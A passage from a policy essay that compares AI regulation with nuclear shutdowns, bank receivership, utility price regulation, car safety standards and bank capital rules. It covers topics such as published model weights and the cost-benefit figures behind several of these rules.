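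A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make the pause compulsory. It would stop training of all covered systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This is closer to a moratorium on building reactors than to an order closing a dangerous one. An order to stop a single training run would be easier to justify, but it should also cover the company's internal use of the model, since a partly trained model can act on the company's computers.

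### Taking over a developer

No American agency has the powers over a failing AI developer that the FDIC has over a failing bank. The developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy, where the court's main job is to deal fairly with creditors. The creditors might want to sell the models to the highest bidder, and the security staff might leave before the sale was complete.

A receiver could keep the service running, protect the models from theft and continue to monitor for misuse. Its job would be harder than the FDIC's when it takes over a failed bank in a weekend, because the only buyers able to run the business might be close rivals. The computers may belong to a cloud company that expects payment, and much of the firm's value lies in employees who are free to leave. The largest banks already have to write plans for their own failure. A law could similarly require each large developer to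 prepare for receivership and set aside enough money for several months of computing and security.

Deciding when to step in would be just as hard. An AI developer can be both rich and dangerous, so its capital is a poor measure of its safety. Regulators could instead tie automatic restrictions to facts that are easy to establish, such as a late incident report, a serious security flaw left unfixed past its deadline, or a failed test of the company's ability to shut down its own model. As with banks, officials would also need discretion to act on dangers these triggers don't cover.

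### Why published weights cannot come back

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, after which they cannot switch the model off, monitor its use or make users install a safety update. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Car recalls rely partly on serial numbers and state records of who owns each car. Nobody keeps such records for copies of a file. If a million people downloaded a model and 99% obeyed an order to delete it, a far higher share than comply with car recalls, 10,000 people would still have copies and could make more. The R Street Institute raises a related objection to export controls on software, arguing that such controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints.

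Governments could still ask the main download sites to remove the file and cloud companies to refuse to run it. These steps would matter most for models too large to run on ordinary computers. The European Commission's power to order a recall would have the same limits, because the developer cannot retrieve other people's copies. Theft of a secret model's weights would be equally irreversible.

Some customers value published weights for this reason. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers called the June shutdown a "kill switch" and saw it as further proof that the European Union needs its own AI. If a company in Paris runs a published model on its own computers, the US government cannot cut off its access by sending a letter. But a regulator that wants to prevent a dangerous release has to act before the weights are published, and should test the model with its safeguards removed, since some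 users will remove them.

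## Regulating prices, profits and access as for a utility

European customers who want models that American officials cannot switch off worry about dependence as well as safety. Electricity customers have a similar worry, because one company usually owns the only wires to their homes. State commissions therefore decide what that company may charge, how much profit it may make and whom it must serve.

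### How a commission sets a price

A commission starts with the total revenue the utility needs in a year:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of a power station over its working life. The rate base is the invested capital on which the utility is allowed to earn a set return, roughly what it has spent on plant and wires minus past depreciation. Take a utility with operating costs of $400 million, depreciation of $100 million, a rate base of $3 billion and an allowed return of 9%:

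$400 million + $100 million + (9% × $3 billion) = $770 million, before tax

If it sells 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, its average price before tax is 11 cents.

The utility proposes these figures in a rate case, which often takes most of a year. The commission's staff and groups representing customers can challenge them. The return is supposed to match what investors could earn from businesses of similar risk, but the utility is not strictly guaranteed to earn it. Until the next rate case, the utility usually keeps the savings if it cuts its costs and bears the loss if they rise.

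In exchange for an exclusive territory, the utility must serve anyone there who will pay the approved price, and must give similar customers equal access on equal terms. When American railroads charged more per mile for short local trips than for long ones, they left rural communities stranded, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*. Regulators responded by making railroads keep standard accounts and disclose their prices.

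### The incentive to build too much

If the commission lets the utility in the example add another $1 billion of plant, its allowed return rises by $90 million a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this can distort a utility's choices. Suppose investors would supply the money for a 7% return, or $70 million a year. The existing owners would gain the other $20 million. If the utility could instead avoid building the plant by spending $60 million a year on maintenance, customers would pay less, but the owners would earn nothing extra.

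The Averch-Johnson effect occurs only when regulators allow a higher return than investors require, and statistical tests in the 1970s gave conflicting results on how much it mattered in practice. Groundwork Collaborative, which favours public ownership of power, argues in *Gridlocked* (2026) that the present system rewards inefficient building. It reports that utilities requested a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, but the requests alone do not prove waste, since storms, fuel prices and growing demand also raise costs.

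Commissions guard against waste mainly through prudence reviews, in which they ask whether spending was reasonable given what managers knew at the time. If it was not, shareholders pay. In the 1980s, commissions refused to let utilities recover billions of dollars spent on nuclear plants. Utilities became wary of building more, so states that wanted new reactors offered them more protection in advance.

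### V.C. Summer

In 2007, South Carolina passed a law that let a utility charge customers for the cost of financing a reactor while it was still under construction. Once the state commission had approved the project, the utility could also recover its spending if it later abandoned the reactor, provided the decision to abandon it was prudent.

South Carolina Electric & Gas and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility, then began building two reactors at the V.C. Summer site. They expected to spend about $10 billion, but later estimates exceeded $20 billion. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was in charge of building them, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. The owners abandoned the project that July after spending about $9 billion.

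By then South Carolina Electric & Gas had raised its rates nine times for the project, and its customers had paid about $2 billion. In 2018 the commission approved a settlement under which they would pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years, for reactors that had never produced electricity. Shareholders also lost heavily, and two executives went to prison for fraud after concealing how badly the work was going. The company had kept a critical outside assessment from the commission, so officials approved rate increases without some of the most important evidence.

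Data centres could leave customers with similar bills. MacCarthy and Klaus, in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, warn that utilities may build for AI demand that later disappears. They want data centres to pay for the equipment that serves them and to make long-term commitments. Ohio already requires this of large new data centres served by AEP Ohio, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026). For up to 12 years, these data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, so a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 20 still pays for 85.

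### Reactors without a guaranteed return

From the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. The new owners sold power at market prices, and no commission set their return. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is shut. This gave the owners a strong reason to keep reactors running, and critics feared that they would neglect safety to do it.

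Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared operating performance before and after the change, using 40 years of reactor-level records. They found that performance rose by 10%, mostly because outages were shorter. In an earlier version of the paper, they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year, or roughly $50 million for each reactor sold. They also estimated that it avoided almost 40 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year.

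These are large gains, but the study can't fully separate the effect of market prices from that of new management. Many reactors went to companies that already ran several others and could move experienced crews between them. The states that opened their markets also tended to have expensive electricity, so their reactors were not a random sample.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at other reactors over the same years. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity. In a summary for the London School of Economics, she claimed only that safety was no worse.

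This is good evidence that ordinary safety does not require a guaranteed return. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, so maintenance can improve both safety and profit. But meltdowns are too rare for the study to have measured their risk. The results also don't show what would happen without safety regulation, because the NRC and the industry's own inspectors kept monitoring every reactor.

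Owners without a guaranteed return may also ask politicians for help when prices fall. In 2019 Ohio approved subsidies for two reactors, including Davis-Besse, after FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to a group secretly controlled by the speaker of the state's House. The legislature repealed the subsidies in 2021.

### Which parts of AI resemble a utility

Sam Altman called intelligence a utility at a BlackRock conference in March 2026 to describe how it would be sold. He expects that "people buy it from us on a meter", as Dellinger (2026) quotes him in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. Metering doesn't determine who sets the price or whether the seller may turn a customer away, and Altman did not propose that a commission decide either question. He also said he wanted intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", borrowing a phrase the head of the Atomic Energy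 Commission used about electricity in 1954.

Others do mean regulation. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that the large models on which other products are built are similar enough to electric infrastructure to justify regulating them the same way. Sitaraman is more careful in his October 2026 essay, where he asks which layers of the industry need regulation and which tools suit each. Utility law never had one plan for every industry, and lawmakers decided what counted as a utility by analogy rather than a strict checklist. Competition could fail even where a single network was not the cheapest option, because a service became more valuable as more people used it or because customers found it too hard to switch.

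Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose several tools from utility law, including equal access, price regulation and structural separation, which stops a company that controls an essential service from also owning businesses that depend on it. Congress used separation in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* matches similar tools to different parts of the AI industry. The table combines these proposals.

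| Layer | Competition | Proposed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few firms dominate important stages of production | Subsidies for more producers, and equal terms for buyers |
| Cloud computing | Three firms dominate | Separation, equal access, common technical standards and a public alternative |
| Models | Several developers take turns in the lead | Equal terms for businesses that build on a model |
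| Applications | Many sellers, some owned by companies that also supply models or computing | No special terms for the owner's own products |

The case is strongest for cloud computing, in which companies rent out computers over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of this market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. They also offer their own AI models, so other developers may depend on a competitor for computing. The cloud companies often invest in their customers too. AI companies received 55.2% of their investment, by value, from other AI companies, according to a Bank for International Settlements finding reported in the Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics*. Such investments give a cloud company a reason to favour the developers it partly owns, though they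 can be sensible, because a supplier knows its customers' finances better than an outside lender does.

Switching cloud companies can also be difficult. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, explains in *AI is getting cheaper. It’s also risking becoming a walled garden* that an application can come to rely on half a dozen services from one cloud company. Even if another company offers cheaper computing, moving would mean rewriting much of the application. Pennarun's company could benefit if customers found it easier to move, but the difficulty he describes is real. Common technical standards would address this difficulty more directly than a price cap.

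Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go further by barring companies from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Google owns both, so it would have to split up. Separation would remove its reason to favour its own models, but could create a security problem, because every developer would have to run its most valuable models on another company's computers. An equal-access rule would be less disruptive but harder to enforce, because a cloud company can favour its own models in ways that are difficult to detect, such as giving them the newest chips first.

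PYMNTS's sceptical article *Competition Across the AI Stack* warns that regulators may focus on whichever layer is already profitable and overlook the real barriers to entry. The warning is reasonable for cloud computing, which was profitable long before the AI boom. Regulators should therefore look for evidence that customers cannot leave or that rivals cannot get computing on fair terms, and not rely on high profits alone.

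### Why price control does not suit AI models now

Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. At that pace, the price would fall by more than 90% during a ten-month rate case, and the maximum price a commission approved would be far above the market price.

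These figures are for a fixed level of ability, so a customer who always wants the newest model may save much less. Prices can also rise when computing power is scarce. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* predicts that growing demand will force AI companies to charge more or turn customers away. A price cap would not produce more chips, so it would mostly change which customers got access.

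Competition among developers also weakens the case for price control. The lead changes hands often, and businesses, unlike households served by a single set of electric wires, can choose among several developers or run a published model themselves.

Guaranteeing developers a return on their investment could be harmful as well as unnecessary. With a 9% return, a developer that added $100 billion of computing to its rate base could collect another $9 billion a year from its customers. It would have a reason to build larger training systems even if nobody needed them, and customers might have to pay for a failed model, as South Carolinians paid for the abandoned reactors at V.C. Summer. The guarantee would also encourage the investment that produces the dangerous capabilities a regulator may be worried about.

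### Market power and danger

A monopoly harms its customers by charging too much and selling too little, so a utility commission tries to lower the price and extend the service. If a product is dangerous because of what people can do with it, wider access can increase the danger. A strict duty to serve would have prevented Anthropic from limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Utility law permits some limits of this kind because it lets a utility treat customers differently for a good reason. An AI law could let developers screen customers for security risks, as long as they applied the same published criteria to everyone, including their own business partners.

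The aims also conflict over the speed of development. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. If they did agree, the slowdown may have left customers with worse products but given the public more time to prepare for new dangers.

The best safety argument for treating developers as utilities is that a company with a protected market has less reason to race and is freer to help others with safety, as nuclear operators were in 1979. But the government would have to choose which developers to protect, and foreign rivals could still race them. Hausman's results also give little reason to expect that a guaranteed income would make a developer more careful. Safety rules that apply equally to all developers would reduce the advantage of neglecting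 safety without protecting anyone's profits.

Price control might be worth considering if one developer stayed ahead for years, its customers could not switch, and its prices stayed well above its costs. A commission would now struggle to work out those costs, because a company that owns chips, data centres and models can divide its spending among them as it likes. Congress could require the largest cloud companies and developers to keep standard accounts for each business, as railroads once had to. This would cost far less than price regulation and would help officials find out whether a cloud company charges rival developers more than it charges its own.

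## Costs and benefits: car safety rules

Licences, standards, inspectors and recalls all cost money, so anyone choosing among them needs to know what they achieve. Car safety rules are the best example for learning how to measure this, because tens of thousands of Americans die in crashes every year and the government has recorded every fatal crash since 1975.

### Putting a value on a smaller risk

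To analyse the costs and benefits of a safety rule, economists estimate how many more deaths and injuries there would be without it. They put a monetary value on preventing these and subtract the cost of complying. Then they change their assumptions to see whether the result still holds.

Regulators convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year in return for $1,420 more pay. On average, one more of them will die each year, and together they receive an extra $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for transport rules. The department updates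 the figure as prices and incomes rise, and the figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

The $14.2 million figure reflects the extra pay workers accept for small risks of death, not what anyone would accept for certain death. It can still be questioned, because workers may not know how dangerous a job is or may have no safer one to choose. Economists therefore disagree about the right number, and an analysis is more convincing if a much lower number would give the same answer.

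### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set a minimum standard for it, and the department's highway safety agency, NHTSA, did so in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule requires a car to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

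Most new cars already had some form of the technology. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to introduce it, and by the end of 2023 each had put it in at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The agency therefore counted only the cost of upgrading these systems to the new standard, which it estimated at $354 million a year. That is about $22 per vehicle if Americans buy 16 million new vehicles a year.

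The agency worked in 2020 prices, and the value of a statistical life for that year was $11.6 million. Counting only the deaths avoided gives:

(360 × $11.6 million) − $354 million = about $3.8 billion a year

With injuries included, the agency estimated net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lives. The range comes from discounting, which gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. A safety benefit worth $100 ten years from now counts as $74 today at a discount rate of 3% a year, or $51 at 7%.

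The rule would still be worthwhile if some of these numbers were badly wrong. Even if complying cost five times as much, the lives saved would be worth more than the cost. But this assumes that the systems can do what the rule requires. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

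On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for complying with its 2024 automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in the agency's tests, systems in 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light. The agency worries in its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, that carmakers may be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them.

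Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). If the agency's 2024 estimate is right and makers could meet the original deadline, the delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of the cars sold in those two years, and to fewer if they couldn't. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty judging whether developers could meet a deadline whenever it required a safeguard that they had not yet made reliable.

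### Counting lives after the fact

Estimates made before a rule takes effect are partly guesses, so NHTSA also checks the results afterwards. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) combines the agency's evaluations of individual safety features. Each evaluation compared deaths in vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers added the feature.

If 1,000 drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 12.1% of them, leaving 879 deaths. Seat belts would have saved 42% of the rest, leaving 510, and air bags would then have cut the deaths to 381. Kahane did this calculation in reverse, starting from recorded deaths. If 381 drivers died in cars with all three features, about 1,000 would have died without them, so the features saved 619.

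He applied this method to the federal records of fatal crashes and extended it to earlier years. His total was 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012.

Deaths of vehicle occupants per mile driven fell by 81% over the same period, but safer vehicles were only part of the reason. Kahane estimated that they cut the risk by 56%, and that everything else, including better roads, better medical care and changes in who was driving, cut it by 57%. The two reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or 19%, of the original risk. Crediting the whole decline to car regulation would therefore greatly exaggerate its effect.

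In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) updated the figures and included costs. They estimated that more than 860,000 lives were saved from 1968 to 2019. Their cost estimates came largely from contractors who had taken sample vehicles apart to find out how much the safety equipment added to the price. The average 2019 car had $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965. This equipment also made the car 239 pounds heavier, so they included the cost of the extra fuel.

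The total cost was $1.05 trillion in 2019 prices, or about $1.2 million for each life saved if the avoided injuries are given no value. Simons and colleagues valued all the benefits at $17.3 trillion, more than 16 times the cost. Most of the benefit is the value people place on staying alive and healthy. Savings on medical bills, lost work, vehicle damage and similar expenses came to $3.7 trillion, which exceeds the total cost even without counting that value.

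### How much credit the rules deserve

These totals include equipment that carmakers installed before or without a rule requiring it. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* nonetheless credits the agency's standards with saving all 860,000 lives. Simons and colleagues credit the standards with about 552,000 of those lives, or 64%.

They based the division on how many new vehicles already had a feature just before the agency proposed to require it. If 30% had it then and all vehicles had it later, they counted 30% as voluntary and credited the rule with the other 70%. This assumes that voluntary adoption would have stopped growing. But the share of new light trucks, a category that includes SUVs, with electronic stability control rose from 17% in 2004 to 49% in 2007, before the requirement began to take effect. Many more would probably have had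 it by 2012 without a rule.

Carmakers also had commercial reasons to improve. IIHS, a research group funded by insurers, attributes safer vehicles to consumer ratings as well as federal standards. But some carmakers may have installed a feature early because they expected a rule, and the calculation counts those installations as voluntary.

State laws also account for some of the lives saved. The number saved each year more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, mainly because states began requiring people to wear the seat belts already in their cars. The cost estimate leaves out the publicity campaigns that encouraged people to wear them.

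Even so, the standards seem well worth their cost. The equipment attributed to them cost $586 billion. If they saved only half as many lives as Simons and colleagues estimate, the cost would be about $2.1 million per life, still far below the value of a statistical life.

### Drivers who feel safer

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving faster or less carefully. He used trends from before the federal standards to predict later death rates and found that actual rates through 1972 were no lower than predicted. His results suggested that any lives saved inside cars were offset by more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

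If he was right, Kahane's total is too high. Many of the evaluations behind it measure how likely someone is to die in a given type of crash, so they would miss an increase in the number of crashes.

Later studies mostly found a smaller response from drivers. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some evidence that drivers took more risks, but concluded that the standards still saved many lives. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car. The laws reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had claimed.

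Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) got a result closer to Peltzman's. They followed drivers in Washington State and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers responded to the extra safety by driving faster. But their study covered far fewer crashes than the national records, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

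Peltzman was probably right that some drivers take more risks in safer cars, but wrong that this cancels the benefit. The effect may be larger for AI, because a company that believes an AI agent is safe may give it access to bank accounts or critical computer systems, where any remaining failure would do more harm.

### Faster progress abroad

American road deaths fell by about 41% between 1972 and 2011, while Dutch deaths fell by about 80%. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that from 2000 to 2013, road deaths per person fell by 31% in the United States and by an average of 56% in 19 other rich countries. American road deaths then rose, reaching nearly 43,000 in 2021, the most in 16 years, CBS News reports.

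This comparison is consistent with Kahane's estimates, since other rich countries also had seat belts, air bags and stability control. Americans drive more than most Europeans, and many of the other countries did more to control speeding and drunk driving. The comparison shows that good vehicle standards could not make up for weak policies in other areas.

One difference does concern vehicle design. American standards concentrated on people inside the car, while European regulators began testing the fronts of new cars in the 2000s for the harm they do to pedestrians. Of the 27,621 people Kahane counted as saved in 2012, only 103 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links a rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs.

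Car buyers, like AI customers, have more reason to pay for their own protection than for the safety of others. A regulator should therefore count harm to non-customers separately, so that it is not obscured in a total that includes customers' gains.

### From standards to recalls

The benefits came mostly from standards, but from the mid-1970s NHTSA gradually wrote fewer ambitious standards and pursued more recalls. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst explain that recalls were easier to defend in court. Judges demanded detailed evidence for a new standard, as in the 1972 case about crash-test dummies, but readily supported the agency when it ordered a manufacturer to fix a defect.

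A recall normally brings a faulty car up to the safety level its maker intended, while a new standard can raise that level for every car. General Motors compensated the families of 124 people who died over several years because of its faulty ignition switch. Stability control saved 1,362 lives in 2012 alone, when only about a fifth of the cars and light trucks on the road had it. Recalls may also save lives because fear of them makes manufacturers more careful, but those lives are hard to count.

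Mashaw and Harfst returned to the subject in 2017 and found that the agency's newer rules mostly required technology that carmakers were already introducing. Such rules cost little and are easy to defend in court, but they save fewer additional lives. If Congress creates an AI regulator and makes standards much harder to defend in court than orders to fix individual models, the regulator will probably also come to require mostly what AI companies are already doing.

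### Small accidents and good records

Kahane could measure the effect of a steering column because fatal crashes are common, fairly similar and well recorded. Cars with and without a new feature also share the roads for years, so researchers can compare them. Feedback usually arrives within a few years, though not immediately. Some cars had stability control by 2002, but NHTSA could not include it in a 2004 study because too few had been on the road for long enough.

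Rules to prevent AI catastrophes are harder to evaluate because they have none of these advantages. Regulators have no past disasters to count, no similar world without the rule to compare with, and no feedback until a disaster happens. Suppose a type of disaster would occur once every 50 years on average, and a rule halves the risk. The chance of getting through 20 years without one would be 82% with the rule and 67% without it, so 20 quiet years would be weak evidence of whether the rule worked.

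The value of a statistical life is also a poor guide to what a society should pay to avoid losing a city, let alone everyone, because it comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves.

Smaller AI accidents, such as break-ins by AI agents, fraud and harmful medical advice, could become common enough to study much as NHTSA studies crashes. Researchers would need developers to report these accidents in a standard form. Developers would also need to report how much people used each model because, as with robotaxi crashes, the number of accidents alone would not show which model was more dangerous.

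## Costs and benefits: bank capital rules

Economists can count the drivers whom seat belts have saved, but no country has had enough banking crises to measure a capital rule that way. Crises are still common enough to support a rough estimate, since a typical country has one every 20 to 25 years. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before they reach depositors, so more of it should make crises rarer. It can also make loans dearer, because shareholders want a higher return than depositors do. Economists weigh the two effects with a formula:

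yearly net benefit = (fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − yearly output lost to dearer credit

### The Basel Committee's calculation

In *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks, estimated each part of the formula. It measured capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, where safe assets such as government bonds count for less than ordinary loans. Before the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, banks' capital averaged about 7% of risk-weighted assets, or about 5% of total assets.

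The committee averaged six models to estimate the yearly chance of a crisis. Some estimated the link between banks' capital and later crises in several countries, while others simulated groups of banks getting into trouble together. The average estimate was 4.6% with capital of 7%, and 3.0% with capital of 8%. Each further point of capital helps less, because the banks are already further from insolvency.

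The cost of a crisis depends mostly on whether the economy fully recovers. If output returns to its old path, the median estimate of the total loss is 19% of one year's GDP. If output stays below that path for good, the loss recurs every year. The committee discounted future losses at 5% a year, so a permanent loss totals 21 times its yearly amount. Among studies that allow for lasting damage, the median loss is 158% of one year's GDP, equivalent to a permanent drop of 7.5%. The median of all comparable studies is 63%, equivalent to a permanent drop of 3%.

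On the cost side, the committee estimated that each extra percentage point of capital raises loan rates by 0.13 percentage points and reduces output by 0.09%. It assumed that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers, and that shareholders would still want a return of about 15% from a safer bank. Both assumptions probably make the estimated cost too high.

With the 63% figure, raising capital from 7% to 8% gives:

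(4.6% − 3.0%) × 63% − 0.09% = about 0.9% of GDP a year

In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, that is worth about $270 billion a year. The table gives the committee's own results, which differ slightly because of rounding. The last three columns show the yearly net benefit compared with capital of 7%, as a share of GDP.

| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | If a crisis costs 19% of GDP | If it costs 63% | If it costs 158% |
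|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.20% | 0.87% | 2.32% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.33% | 1.71% | 4.70% |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.21% | 1.96% | 5.73% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1.92% | 5.90% |

The best capital ratio is 10% if crises do no lasting damage and 13% with the middle estimate. With the highest estimate, the net benefit is still growing at 15%. Raising the ratio from 14% to 15% costs 0.09% of GDP and cuts the chance of a crisis by only about 0.1 percentage points. That cut is worth about 0.16% of GDP if a crisis costs 158% of GDP, so the extra capital is worthwhile, but it is worth only 0.02% if a crisis costs 19%.

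The best capital ratio also depends on the cost of credit. In the committee's models, each extra percentage point of capital reduces output by between 0.02% and 0.35%. At 0.35%, the best ratio under the middle estimate of damage would fall from 13% to about 10%.

The committee gave less weight to the 158% figure because it may attribute too much lost output to crises. A crisis often follows an unsustainable boom, and economists who assume the boom would have continued will overestimate the loss. Slower productivity growth could also reduce output for years and help cause the crisis. But governments intervened heavily in most of the crises in the data, and the losses would probably have been larger without their help.

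### Later estimates of the best level

Economists at the Bank of England concluded in 2015 that the best level of capital for British banks was between 10% and 14% of risk-weighted assets. They expected new rules for winding down failing banks to make crises rarer and less damaging, which would reduce the benefit of extra capital.

Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2019) also allowed for such rules and for new requirements on banks' access to cash. Yet they put the best capital level for American banks between just over 13% and 26% in *An Empirical Economic Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, which the Federal Reserve first circulated in 2017. They attribute the wide range to uncertain inputs, including the output lost in a crisis.

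The International Monetary Fund's *Benefits and Costs of Bank Capital* (2016) instead estimates how much capital would have covered banks' losses in past crises. It found that 15% to 23% would have been enough in most of them. This method avoids estimating the lasting damage from crises, but it can't show whether the last few percentage points of capital were worth their cost.

Barth and Miller found that the benefits and costs of capital requirements balance when capital is 19% of total assets. That would be roughly 27% of risk-weighted assets, based on the Basel Committee's conversion of 7% of risk-weighted assets to 5% of total assets.

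The banks in the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test started with capital of 13.4% of risk-weighted assets. Of these estimates, only the Basel Committee's estimate that assumes crises do no lasting damage puts the best level clearly below that. The comparison is rough because regulators have tightened the definitions since 2010, and the banks' ratio would be higher under the old ones.

### What the 2008 rescues cost the public

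Deborah Lucas, a finance professor at MIT, estimated in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019) that the rescues cost the American public about $500 billion, or 3.5% of GDP in 2009. More than $300 billion of that went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed mortgages and were not banks.

Lucas counted the risk that taxpayers took at the time of the rescues. If the government pays $100 for shares that private investors would buy for only $75, it has given away $25, even if the shares later recover. People sometimes claim that the rescues made a profit because the Treasury got back more than it put into the banks, but that comparison leaves out the risk.

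Her total is much smaller than most estimates of lost output, and the two cannot simply be added together, because a rescue mostly moves money from taxpayers to a failing firm's creditors, while a recession destroys income. The rescues probably also made the recession less severe. But they created a less visible problem, moral hazard, because creditors who expect another rescue have less reason to avoid risky banks.

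### The cost to small banks and borrowers

Small banks need compliance staff, as large banks do, but have less income to pay them. In a survey of community banks analyzed by Dahl, Meyer and Neely (2016), compliance made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. The banks estimated these costs themselves, and the figures cover all regulation, including rules against money laundering, so capital rules account for only part of them. Since 2020, many small banks have been able to use one simple capital ratio instead of calculating risk weights.

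Inflation can add to the burden. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman complained that some dollar thresholds have not changed in four decades. Prices have roughly tripled in that time, so a bank can cross one without growing in real terms. The $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York AI laws will have the same problem unless lawmakers adjust it.

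For borrowers, the main dispute is over how much more expensive credit becomes when banks must hold more capital. Brookings' *Higher Bank Capital Requirements Would Come at a Price* argues against the belief that banks could have far more capital at almost no economic cost. That belief starts from the sound argument that shareholders should accept a lower return when a bank becomes safer, but taxes and other frictions mean that this only partly offsets the cost of the extra capital. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010) estimated that adding capital equal to 4% of total assets would raise a bank's funding costs by only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, which suggests that most of the cost is offset.

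The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, uses higher figures. *Fixing What Ain't Broken*, its paper, lists estimates of the GDP lost per point of capital, including $19 billion and $42 billion a year. It attributes the $42 billion to the Basel Committee, although the committee's 0.09% comes to only $27 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Still, the Forum's case is stronger now than it would have been before 2008. Using the middle estimate of crisis damage, raising capital from 7% to 8% is worth almost $290 billion a year before costs, but raising it from 12% to 13% is worth only about $33 billion.

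Sudden increases in capital requirements can do more harm than these long-run estimates suggest. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority gave large banks until the following June to reach a capital ratio of 9%. Gropp and colleagues (2019) compared these banks with others the order did not cover, and found that the large banks met the target mainly by lending less rather than raising new capital. Companies that depended on them for loans invested less and grew more slowly. A long deadline gives banks time to build capital from profits instead.

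### Lending that moves out of the banks

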